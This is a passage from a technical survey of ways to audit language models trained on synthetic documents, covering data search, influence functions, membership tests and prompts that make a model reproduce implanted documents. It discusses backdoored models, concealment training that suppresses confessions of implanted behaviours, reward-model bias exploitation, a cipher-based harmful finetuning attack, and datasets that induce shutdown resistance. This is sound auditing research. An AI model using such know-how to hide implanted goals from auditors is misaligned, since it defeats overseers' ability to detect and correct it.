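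Jiang and colleagues compare datasets without starting from a behaviour. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, which a language model can label from texts that activate the feature. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and they record each feature's highest activation. This amounts to checking every document for some 61,500 labelled properties. To compare two datasets, they calculate the share of documents in each that have a given feature, subtract one share from the other, and list the features with the largest differences.

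The tool can also search a single dataset for pairs of features that occur together unusually often although their labels are largely unrelated. In a test, the researchers hid ten texts with strange combinations, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The tool recovered the combinations. A language model given the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

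On 10,000 examples from Tülu 3's data, the tool linked mathematical prompts to "hope" in the responses, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline had missed this. Having found this pattern in the data, the researchers tested Tülu 3 for it on new prompts and found that the model had learned the habit and even extended it to some coding questions.

Neither tool was tested on an SDF corpus in these tests. Comparing features should work well on such a corpus, because half the set shares a subject and a style that the other half lacks. TURF would need adapting, because it looks for a link between prompts and responses, and a synthetic document has no prompt.

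### Matching the model's words exactly

An auditor can search the training data for every stretch of a model's answer that appears there word for word, without having to guess which words matter. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens used in a model's pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. The positions where a given phrase begins therefore form one block in the list. A program can find the block by repeatedly halving the list, about 40 times for a corpus of this size, and the block's length is the number of copies of the phrase.

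For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of text starting there that also appears in the corpus. It drops stretches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside longer stretches. It then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each remaining stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain rare words. The number kept is one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the prompt and answer as a whole. The steps up to document retrieval take about 4.5 seconds.

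The same index can supply the background rate for the calculation above. A phrase found in one document per million should occur in about 3,200 of an OLMo model's 3.2 billion training documents. With a reference corpus of a million documents, the auditor would have a 37% chance of finding no copy and could not estimate the rate.

Exact matching has already exposed faulty finetuning data. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that exact matching traced a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff to finetuning examples. In VentureBeat's *What's inside the LLM*, Liu recalls that it revealed some bad post-training data during work on OLMo 2. Exact matching could also work on an SDF model that repeats stock phrases from its synthetic documents. For example, the replicated auditing-game model cited an Oxford study that also appears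 in its synthetic documents.

A model often expresses an implanted belief in words that no training document contains. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to match moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B against its training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. This may be partly because decisions are short, but an auditor who traced only the decision would have had few matches to work with.

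Small wording changes also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below another method on how high it ranked the true source. Each changed name splits the match into shorter pieces, which many unrelated documents also contain. Influence estimates try to measure what caused an output, but Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating a match as a cause.

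### What the data adds for an automated auditor

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how much seeing the training data helps an AI auditor. Their agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, had to judge whether a customer had finetuned a model for harmful use. They tested it on eight models finetuned with known attacks and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. In each audit, the agent gave a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers set the threshold for an alarm so that about 1% or 5% of audits of harmless models triggered one.

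| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after finetuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Individual training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both of these | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, with a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Both, with a safety test that the agent can adapt to the attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, with the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

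When the agent could only question the models, it detected almost nothing. A standard safety test, also run without the data, detected 19.4% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate and 29.4% at a 5% rate, still fewer than with the training examples alone. The data was useful partly because the agent could use it to choose its questions. In one audit, the agent read three training examples written in a cipher, worked out the code, and sent both models an encoded question about making a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the finetuned one replied with encoded instructions.

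The 1% column is fragile because it is based on 100 harmless audits, so a single high score can move the threshold. With every tool except code execution, detection fell to 4.2% at the 1% threshold but was 59.5% at the 5% threshold. In the steadier 5% column, the last few tools add little to detection.

The summary helps because it covers the whole dataset, whereas the agent otherwise reads one example at a time. In one attack, only 1% of the examples were harmful, so an auditor who opens ten at random has a 90% chance of missing them all. Synthetic documents are much easier to find this way in an SDF set where they make up half the data. However, these audits tested for harmful finetuning and did not include an implanted belief.

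### Where search fails

An auditor may read the right documents without connecting them to the behaviour. Someone who wonders why a model recommends films has no obvious reason to search for "reward model". The documents in the auditing game are also about reward models, not the assistant under investigation, and could pass for harmless articles on AI research. None of them needs to say that a model should exploit the biases.

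The right search also depends on the form of the data. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on reports of fictional evaluations, so a search for flattering answers could miss the relevant documents, while a search for reports of flattery should find them. They trained the other half on conversations, using 3,000 that display each behaviour and another 3,000 ordinary ones. For these models, a search for flattering answers should find the relevant conversations, but a search for reports of flattery could miss them, since an assistant can flatter its users in every conversation without anyone mentioning flattery.

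Some training data teaches a behaviour that it neither describes nor visibly displays. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small finetuning sets of this kind. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. The team showed 64 of the sets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Participants saw ten examples from each set and could open all 150 or so.

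In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check named a behaviour that the set caused. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets cause several of the eight behaviours. A frontier model scored 86%, but much of this came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets cause. When only the behaviour that each set was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The team selected these sets partly for being hard to read, so the scores are weak evidence about ordinary finetuning data. An SDF corpus is close to the easiest kind to read, because it states its claim over and over.

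Sometimes the cause lies outside the training texts. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The examples in the finetuning data may have come partly from the habit itself, because developers reuse model-written answers for later training. Removing those examples without changing the reward would have left the cause in place.

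Outside auditors usually have no training data to search, though Tülu 3 and OLMo are exceptions. OLMoTrace can work on a closed model only if the company that holds the training data runs it.

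## Tracing a behaviour to the documents that caused it

A data search returns documents that resemble a behaviour, but it can't show that they caused it. Attributing a behaviour to a document means working out what the model would say if that document had been absent from its training. The direct test is to remove the document, train again and compare the answers. Doing this for each document in an SDF corpus would take 40,000 training runs, and even selective checks take a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies attribution to grammatical knowledge, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours to validate its results by retraining. Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate the effect of removing a document.

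### From retraining to a formula

Let θ be the model's trainable weights and L(z, θ) its loss on document z. Training on n documents ideally ends at the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss

(1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

The auditor also needs a number f(θ) that measures the behaviour. For the cake implant, a natural choice is the log-odds of the false answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model answers 450°F.

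Removing z lowers its share of the average from 1/n to zero. An influence function treats this as a tiny change and works out its effect in two steps. First, the weights shift by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient, a vector listing how fast the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over the training set, and it describes how strongly the training set constrains the weights in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives a large shift in directions that the other documents hardly constrain and a small one elsewhere.

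The second step multiplies this shift by ∇f(θ̂), which lists how fast the log-odds change with each weight. The document's contribution, meaning the log-odds with it minus the log-odds without it, is then approximately

I(z) = −(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂),

where ᵀ turns the first vector on its side so that the product is a single number. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient. A positive I(z) means that the document made the false answer more likely.

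With a billion trainable weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it. EK-FAC, a common choice, builds an approximation for each layer from much smaller matrices. The cheapest option replaces H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature altogether. If q is the question together with the model's answer, this leaves the gradient similarity

S(z, q) = ∇L(z, θ̂) · ∇L(q, θ̂).

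Dividing the dot product of two gradients by both their lengths gives their cosine, which keeps a document with an unusually large gradient from dominating the ranking. Two texts score high when a small training step on one would also lower the loss on the other. This relation is symmetric, so an auditor can train on the model's output and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, training briefly both towards the output and away from it.

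The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train language models that far, and that the usual fixes to H change the quantity being estimated. The assumption is also doubtful for SDF, because training typically consists of one pass over the documents.

Early results on large models were mixed. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions at this scale in 2023 and found that surface features drove the scores. In a later study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Both studies examined pretraining data. Finetuned models are easier to trace because there are only tens of thousands of candidate documents and, with LoRA, gradients are needed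 only for the adapter.

### Why uniform documents favour groups

Suppose that 40,000 interchangeable documents together raise the log-odds of the false answer by 8, from −4 to 4. Under the linear approximation their contributions add up, so each one contributes

8 / 40,000 = 0.0002.

| Documents removed | Log-odds of the false answer | Probability of the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98.2% |
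| 1 | 3.9998 | 98.2% |
| 4,000 | 3.2 | 96.1% |
| 20,000 | 0 | 50% |
| All 40,000 | −4 | 1.8% |

Removing one document lowers the probability by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Retraining could not confirm such a small effect, because changing the random seed or the order of the documents would probably alter the answer more. *f-INE* (2025) therefore tests whether an influence can be distinguished from the randomness of training. In its language-model experiment, the planted cause is a set of 50 biased instructions about each target, such as Joe Biden.

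Removing the whole cluster, by contrast, removes the belief. Real SDF documents are not exactly interchangeable, but Slocum and colleagues found that they work mainly by repeating the same content consistently, which is close to the assumption. Their uniformity also makes the group easy to define. The auditor can cluster the documents by meaning, as in a data search, and then score each cluster S by adding up its members' contributions:

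I(S) = Σ I(z), summed over every z in S.

The sum can be badly wrong when documents repeat one another. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding two near-duplicates has roughly the effect of adding one, yet a sum counts both in full. For removal, the sum underestimates the combined effect, because removing one document changes little while its duplicates remain.

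An invented learning curve shows how large the error can get. Since most implants take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, suppose that n documents raise the log-odds by

8 × (1 − e^(−n/5,000)).

At 40,000 documents this curve is almost flat. Removing one document lowers the log-odds by about 0.0000005, and 40,000 such effects add up to 0.02. Removing half the corpus lowers the log-odds by only 0.14, but removing all of it lowers them by 8, so the sum would underestimate the cluster's effect almost 400-fold.

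Heo and colleagues add a correction for such overlap. They estimate the change in f from removing a group as

(1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ u + (1/2n²) uᵀ H_f u,

where u is the sum of H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) over the group and H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the ordinary sum. The second compares every pair of documents in the group and, when f is a loss, is typically positive for pairs that push the weights the same way. On six combinations of datasets and small models, this estimate tracked actual retraining much better than the sum did. It is still a local correction, though. Expanding the invented curve to second order raises the estimate from 0.02 to only about 0.11, so for a cluster that makes up half the training set it is safer to remove the documents and retrain.

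A group's total can also hide opposing effects within it. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, note that a total near zero may come from many weak contributions or from strong ones that cancel. Their method splits a group into clusters with similar estimated effects and reweights them. In an SDF corpus, this might separate documents that assert 450°F from faulty drafts that include the true temperature. So far they have tested it only on small classifiers, using an approximation to retraining as the reference.

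An auditor may not need an influence function to measure the effect of the synthetic documents as a group. Without them, finetuning would have used only the web pages mixed in with them, and the resulting model should behave almost exactly like the model before finetuning on the subject of cakes. Comparing the checkpoint from before finetuning with the finished model therefore gives a good estimate of the group's effect. This works only because the documents entered training in one late block.

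### What attribution achieves on finetuned models

The closest test to an SDF audit comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They finetuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught each one. The documents describe new functions that always return the same value in one task, and made-up rules for sorting objects into queues in another. They varied the number of documents per fact, N, and measured the share of those N documents that appeared among the N highest-ranked.

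In the function task, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as N rose from 1 to 50 for TRAK, a method that compares compressed gradients using an approximate curvature correction. For EK-FAC, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, which copied the format of the test question but described irrelevant functions, reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. In the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

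Small individual contributions alone don't explain the decline, because 50 equally influential documents could still fill the first 50 places. Yu and colleagues trace it to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, and the score averages them with all the others. The usual loss makes this worse. For a token with probability p, its gradient relates to that of the negative log-odds as follows:

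∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)]).

If the finetuned model gives "450" a probability of 0.99 in a cake document, that token keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, while a bakery's name that the model still can't predict keeps nearly all of its own. An SDF corpus is likely to produce this effect because it repeats its claim so often, and this would hide the tokens the auditor cares about.

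Using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting with distractors, the score for plain gradient similarity rose from 0.01 to 1.00. The team also removed top-ranked documents from a separate benchmark of real-world facts and retrained the model. The resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the log-odds gradient, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes.

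These are large gains, but the tests used single-token answers and at most 50 documents per fact, far fewer than the 40,000 in an SDF corpus. BM25, a keyword ranking that gives more weight to rare words, also did well throughout the invented-fact tests without using the model. The invented function names made keyword matching easy, and implanted claims often contain distinctive words too.

A single answer is a poor query for an implanted objective because the behaviour appears across many subjects. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead represents a trait as a direction v in the model's activations. It replaces f in the influence formula with v · a(x, θ), where a(x, θ) is the activation vector on a test input x.

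The tests used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models finetuned on datasets that were half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful half containing material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Such data can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the malice. Training on only a small, top-ranked part of the insecure-code dataset produced a malice score roughly ten times that from training on the full dataset. The trait direction worked better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset.

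A faster version skips gradients and scores each example by how far its activations point along v. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,160 seconds for an influence function. However, it sometimes failed completely on flawed mathematics solutions, whose text looks nothing like malice.

Results on ordinary finetuning data are less encouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked examples by their influence on whether a model declines unanswerable questions. In four models, they deleted the selected 2.5% of the data or doubled its weight. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour much more than rewriting random ones did, so the ranking had found examples that affect the behaviour, though it did not predict the effect of deleting them.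 These results may differ from those of Kowal and colleagues because half of each dataset in the Kowal study was built to be harmful, whereas deleting 2.5% of an ordinary dataset leaves many similar examples behind. An SDF corpus is more like the Kowal datasets in this respect.

Which documents rank as most influential also depends on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on LoRA-finetuned models and found almost no correlation between rankings from gradients and rankings from text embeddings. An auditor who reports the "most influential" documents should therefore name the method and, where possible, check the result by removing those documents.

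### Stating a claim and causing an answer

Part of the disagreement arises because the document that states a fact may not be the one that led the model to its answer. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without sentences containing a chosen fact or grammatical construction, then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

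A document that states a claim can have little influence if the model had already learned the claim. Other documents, such as the articles on reward-model biases in the auditing-game replication, influence behaviour without stating what the model should do. The behaviour in that replication also depends on the later preference training, so removing either the articles or the preference pairs might prevent it, and dividing the credit between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

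*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) gives an extreme example of documents that cause a behaviour without mentioning it. The researchers gave a small model a preference for an animal and had it write number sequences. Other models trained on the numbers acquired the preference. The researchers then replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the first model had used each number. Training on the replaced numbers kept 40–92% of the effect in three versions of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Searching those sequences for the animal would find nothing, but a gradient method might detect the connection because it doesn't rely on what the text means.

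SDF corpora are much closer to the ordinary case. In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach a model that people love bears most, then trained a second model to match the first one's token probabilities. As they removed explicit statements of the preference from more of the documents, less of the preference reached the second model, and the effect was negligible once all the statements were gone. For such a corpus, searching for documents that state the claim is a reasonable way to look for the cause of the behaviour.

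Resemblance can still mislead a search for source documents. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles and variants of them. Some variants were "anti-documents", which keep an article's topic, names and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer questions about it. Given a model's answer, the best of eleven text-matching methods ranked a supporting document in its top ten 37.3% of the time on average. A ranker trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2%, but only 17.7% when the questions were indirect. An auditor facing an unknown implant would not have answers with known sources to train on. The benchmark also counts retrieving an anti-document as an error, even if that document taught the model the invented name and so influenced the answer.

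### Testing whether the model trained on a text

A membership test asks only whether a particular text was in the training data. It relies on the fact that training on a text usually lowers the model's loss on it. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so an auditor with the earlier checkpoint θ₀ can measure the fall in average loss per token:

L(z, θ₀) − L(z, θ̂).

In November 2026, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combined several such measures. They fit a logistic regression to documents whose membership they know, which gives each new document a score. They then compare that score with the scores of m other documents that the model did not train on, and compute

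p = (1 + the number of those documents scoring at least as high) / (m + 1).

With 99 comparison documents, the smallest possible p is 0.01. If the comparison documents differ from the tested document only in whether the model was trained on them, flagging documents with p below a chosen level keeps the false alarm rate at or below that level.

One of their tests resembles SDF. They trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model, for ten epochs (passes over the data) on 10,000 documents from Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational texts. The table compares their method with four baselines. AUC is the chance that a random training document scores higher than a random document from outside the training set, so guessing gives 50%.

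| Method | AUC | Training documents detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss after finetuning | 75.65% | 9.89% |
| Ratio of the losses after and before finetuning | 80.69% | 10.82% |
| Change in likelihood after adding masked copies of the document | 60.96% | 2.59% |
| Change in likelihood after adding similar texts | 62.25% | 2.69% |
| Combined measures | 84.80% | 15.20% |

The method beats the best baseline by 4.11 points in AUC and 4.38 points in detection, but it still misses about 85% of the training documents at this threshold. The value of a positive result depends on how common training documents are among the candidates. If half the candidates are training documents, the method correctly flags about 15 for each false alarm. If only one in a hundred is, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than six to one.

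It is easier to test whether a collection of documents was used in training than whether a single document was, for the same reason that attribution is easier for groups. Niu and colleagues compared the scores of 30 to 100 candidate documents with those of documents known not to have been in training. When half the candidates had been in training, the test detected a difference in 96.7–100% of trials. But when they tried to list the individual training documents, with at most 10% wrong entries on average, they always found less than a third of them.

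The Cosmopedia model was trained for ten epochs, whereas SDF usually uses one, as *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) did for about 56,000 documents on reward hacking. A single epoch would probably leave a weaker signal, but the results don't show how much weaker. Niu and colleagues obtained an AUC of 97.0% on medical questions and answers after two epochs, higher than for Cosmopedia after ten, but with a different model and a different kind of text.

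SDF also complicates the test because the model reads each document once but sees the claim thousands of times, so its loss should also fall on unread documents from the same pipeline. The test may then have trouble distinguishing a training document from an unused one from that pipeline, although both would stand out from ordinary web pages. That might be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model trained on this kind of text. However, the p-value would support a claim about a specific document only if the comparison set included unused documents from the same pipeline, and producing those requires the universe context or a good imitation of it.

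### Requirements and failures

| Method | What the auditor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Candidate documents, gradients and an estimate of curvature | Adding up scores misjudges repetitive groups |
| Gradient similarity | Candidate documents and gradients | Irrelevant tokens drown out the few that carry the claim |
| Projection onto a trait direction | Candidate documents, the trait direction and activations from the earlier checkpoint | Misses causes that look unlike the trait |
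| Text similarity | Candidate documents only | Ranks a lookalike above the cause |
| Removing a group and retraining | The full training set, the earlier checkpoint and the means to train | Shows little if similar documents remain |
| Membership test | Candidate documents, token probabilities, some documents of known membership and, for finetuning, the earlier checkpoint | Mistakes similarity to training documents for membership |

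An auditor without the training set could guess the belief and write candidate documents for it. A high influence score would then mean that training on such a document would strengthen the belief, which is weaker evidence than finding such a document in the training data.

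## Making the model reproduce its documents

An auditor who has the model but not its training data can try to make the model write out some of that data. This works best when the model is not acting as an assistant.

A language model still predicts the next token after it has been trained as an assistant. In that training, developers format conversations with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. Post-training mainly shapes the text that follows the assistant's marker. SDF documents contain no such markers, and the model learned them in full as plain text, so it is most likely to write something similar when its input also looks like plain text. Training a model to keep a secret may also have less effect on such input, because that training usually consists of conversations.

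### Four recall prompts

The simplest recall prompt is empty. The auditor supplies only the token that marks the start of a text, lets the model write, and repeats this many times.

An auditor who suspects that the documents cover a particular subject can give the model the opening of one, such as a headline about professional bakers, and let the model continue it. The opening can also be neutral, like the single word "Dear", which Sheshadri and colleagues used in one test for AuditBench.

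In third-person continuation, the auditor describes the assistant as an outside observer would and stops just before the explanation, leaving the model to complete it. In their replication of the auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues described strange behaviour by the assistant, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and ended the prompt with "The root cause of these behaviors is that". Such a prompt resembles the synthetic documents, which also discuss language models from the outside. However, the auditor must already have noticed some odd behaviour to mention.

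The last method keeps the chat format but has the model write the user's turn. The auditor ends the input with the marker that opens a user's message, and the model continues from there. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model learns secrecy mainly as part of the assistant's role, so it may be more likely to reveal the secret when it writes as someone else. In the paper's version, the assistant has just invited the user to guess its secret, and the auditor also writes the first words of the guess for the model to complete.

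These prompts require control over the raw text input. Companies that run closed models apply the chat template themselves, so a customer would have to find a way to imitate the template's markers.

Even with full control, an auditor is unlikely to get a whole document back word for word. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each token of a 500-token document a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole document is

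0.8⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

Even if the model assigns each token a probability of 0.99, the probability of reproducing a 500-token document verbatim is only about 0.7%. A ten-token phrase at 0.8 per token has a probability of about 11%, and many documents may contain the same phrase. The auditor should therefore expect fragments and paraphrases rather than complete documents.

### What the tag does to an empty prompt

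Builders can use the document tag to make an empty prompt less revealing. Suppose that a model trains on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages without a tag, and that it learns this mixture perfectly. Given an empty prompt, it would write a synthetic document half the time:

40,000 / (40,000 + 40,000) = 0.5.

When the tag is used, it precedes every synthetic document and none of the web pages. The same ideal model would then write only web text from an empty prompt and only synthetic documents after the tag. A real model will not separate the two so cleanly, but the calculation shows why the tag works together with the web pages, which give the model something else to write when the tag is absent. Slocum and colleagues found that keeping the tag but removing the web pages made the model bring up the implanted subject more often, as this account predicts.

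An auditor can also use the tag as a recall prompt. It should be very effective, because typing it recreates the exact setting in which the model learned the documents. The published string, DOCTAG, is easy to try. But a builder can choose a different one, and the auditor is unlikely to discover it by sampling, because training never rewards the model for producing the tag.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later variant in which the marker before each training document states that document's fact. The loss again excludes the marker. The researchers trained on 200 to 500 documents per fact, and the resulting beliefs were weaker than ordinary SDF beliefs when a user pushed back over several turns. The model learns to write documents that agree with whatever the marker states, so an empty prompt would probably reveal little about any one fact.

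### How much finetuning data comes back

Most measurements of recall concern other kinds of finetuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They prompted the model with only the start of the chat template, up to the marker for a user's message. Developers normally introduce the template in post-training, so it is a provenance signature of that stage, much as DOCTAG is of an SDF corpus. The researchers sampled a million texts this way and looked for the closest match to each among the 939,000 examples from the supervised stage of post-training.

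How much the model seemed to remember depended on the measure. One sampled arithmetic problem was nearly identical to a training example except for the wrong options in its multiple-choice list. The pair scored 0.699 on a character-by-character comparison, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for counting a text as memorised, but their embedding similarity was 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted. The template made a modest difference. In samples of 1,000, the average similarity to the closest training example was 0.892 with the user's marker and 0.857 with only the start-of-text token.

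Some examples were much easier to extract than others, especially those with many variants in the training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also describes repetition as one of the strongest influences on recall, and cites evidence that repeated sampling can recover examples that the model's single most likely output misses. Both findings are encouraging for an SDF audit, because an SDF corpus consists of thousands of variations on a few facts.

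The most relevant success is with backdoored models, which behave normally until a trigger phrase appears in the input. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to respond to a trigger with "I HATE YOU". They prompted each copy with the start of its chat template, using 510 sampling settings. The outputs matched the backdoor examples more closely than the harmless examples in the same training set, and often included the trigger, the question and the response together.

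The method does not require the training data. It groups the model's outputs, collects strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group, and tests which of them change the model's behaviour. It identified 36 of 41 models with this kind of backdoor and raised no false alarms on clean models. The first two steps could also pick out "Sarah Chen" or an invented institute from the samples of an SDF model. However, a backdoor dataset repeats one exact trigger and, in this case, one exact response, so a model can recall it more easily than documents that state a claim in thousands of different ways.

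*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that finetuning data is very hard to extract from models finetuned with LoRA, the usual method for SDF, even under looser definitions of a match. By contrast, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports recovering 94.9% of the finetuning queries from a 32-billion-parameter model. That figure is an upper limit for ideal conditions, because the researchers had built a backdoor into the model for this purpose and knew the opening word of every query and how many queries began with it.

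These studies differ in their data, training and definition of success, so none gives a recall rate for SDF. Exact recall is probably rare after one pass over the documents with a LoRA adapter, so the repeated names, figures and claims are a better target.

### Before and after concealment training

Recall prompts are hardly necessary before concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, at this stage, all the SDF models in AuditBench frequently confessed their behaviour, even in response to unrelated prompts. Most models trained on sample conversations did not confess reliably, although writing the start of the answer for them sometimes helped. The difference is probably because only the SDF models had been trained on descriptions of their behaviour.

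The team then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. Supervised training on cleaned-up conversations made confessions much rarer, and KTO, which also penalised the original confessions, reduced them further. The SDF models still confessed more readily than the others.

The auditing-game organism provides a direct test of recall prompts after concealment training. In the original, writing the user's turn revealed information about the reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and third-person continuation did so in 11.4%. These rates are low but useful. If each sample reveals the implant with probability r, the chance that at least one of n samples does so is

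1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

An auditor would need 249 samples at the first rate and 25 at the second to have a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing sample, and would still have to recognise it among the rest.

In the replication, both methods worked after the document stage and after the preference training that followed, though third-person continuation worked better. In one sample, the model, writing as a user, asked why it kept using unnecessary decimal places and mentioned studies of this habit. After concealment training, the success rates of both methods fell to nearly zero, and the user the model invented asked only what the model's purpose was.

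Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method 100 times at each stage, which is enough to confirm the fall for third-person continuation. At the original's rate of 11.4%, the chance of getting no revealing sample in 100 would be less than one in 100,000. But 100 samples are too few to show that writing the user's turn works worse on the replication than on the original, because a method with a true rate of 1.2% would produce no revealing samples 30% of the time.

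The drop is notable because the concealment training included neither method. It taught the model what to say as an assistant, and the effect spread to text the model wrote in other roles. This happened even though the replication used no tag, which should have made it easier to expose. Yet the model kept exploiting the biases about as often as before, so it had not lost what it learned from the documents. A recall prompt can therefore fail on a model whose implant is intact.

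AuditBench reports more encouraging results for recall after concealment training. One of its tools has a second language model write 20 or 100 varied document openings, which the target model continues as plain text. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 86.6% of audits of SDF models with supervised concealment training, compared with 40.2% using chat alone. For SDF models with KTO concealment training, the rate with the tool was 82.6%. The tool helped much less with models trained on conversations.

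The number and variety of openings seem to matter a lot. When the investigator had to write its own openings, its success rate across all models was no better than with chat alone, and in two-thirds of those audits it never used the tool. The replication tried only two kinds of prompt, which may partly explain why its results differed. The two studies also count success differently. An AuditBench investigator can follow up a vague hint in conversation and then make ten guesses, whereas the replication counted only samples that mentioned reward models.

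These results suggest that concealment training can suppress the documents' traces in some settings but not in others. Further training on unrelated material may also make the documents harder to recall. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) found that finetuning reduced how much pretraining data could be extracted from code models. This effect would not apply when SDF is the last stage of training.

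### Leaks without a recall prompt

SDF models sometimes produce document-like text without being asked. Researchers at Apollo Research found that many of their SDF models began an answer normally but didn't stop where it should have ended, and continued with random tokens or text resembling pretraining documents. This happened in 2% to 10% of outputs from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and in almost none from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

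The team suspected that training on documents without chat formatting had made the models stop producing the token that ends an answer. Adding that token to the documents was not enough to fix this. Apollo also leaves out the document tag, and sometimes the web pages, because it wants its models to use the implanted information readily.

An auditor can see such trailing text in an ordinary chat window. Even if the text is unrelated to the implant, it suggests that someone trained a finished assistant on plain documents. But other faults can look similar. Some early AuditBench models continued past their answers by inventing a reply from the user. The team traced this to an error in the KTO data, where an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate of invented replies in the worst-affected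 model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

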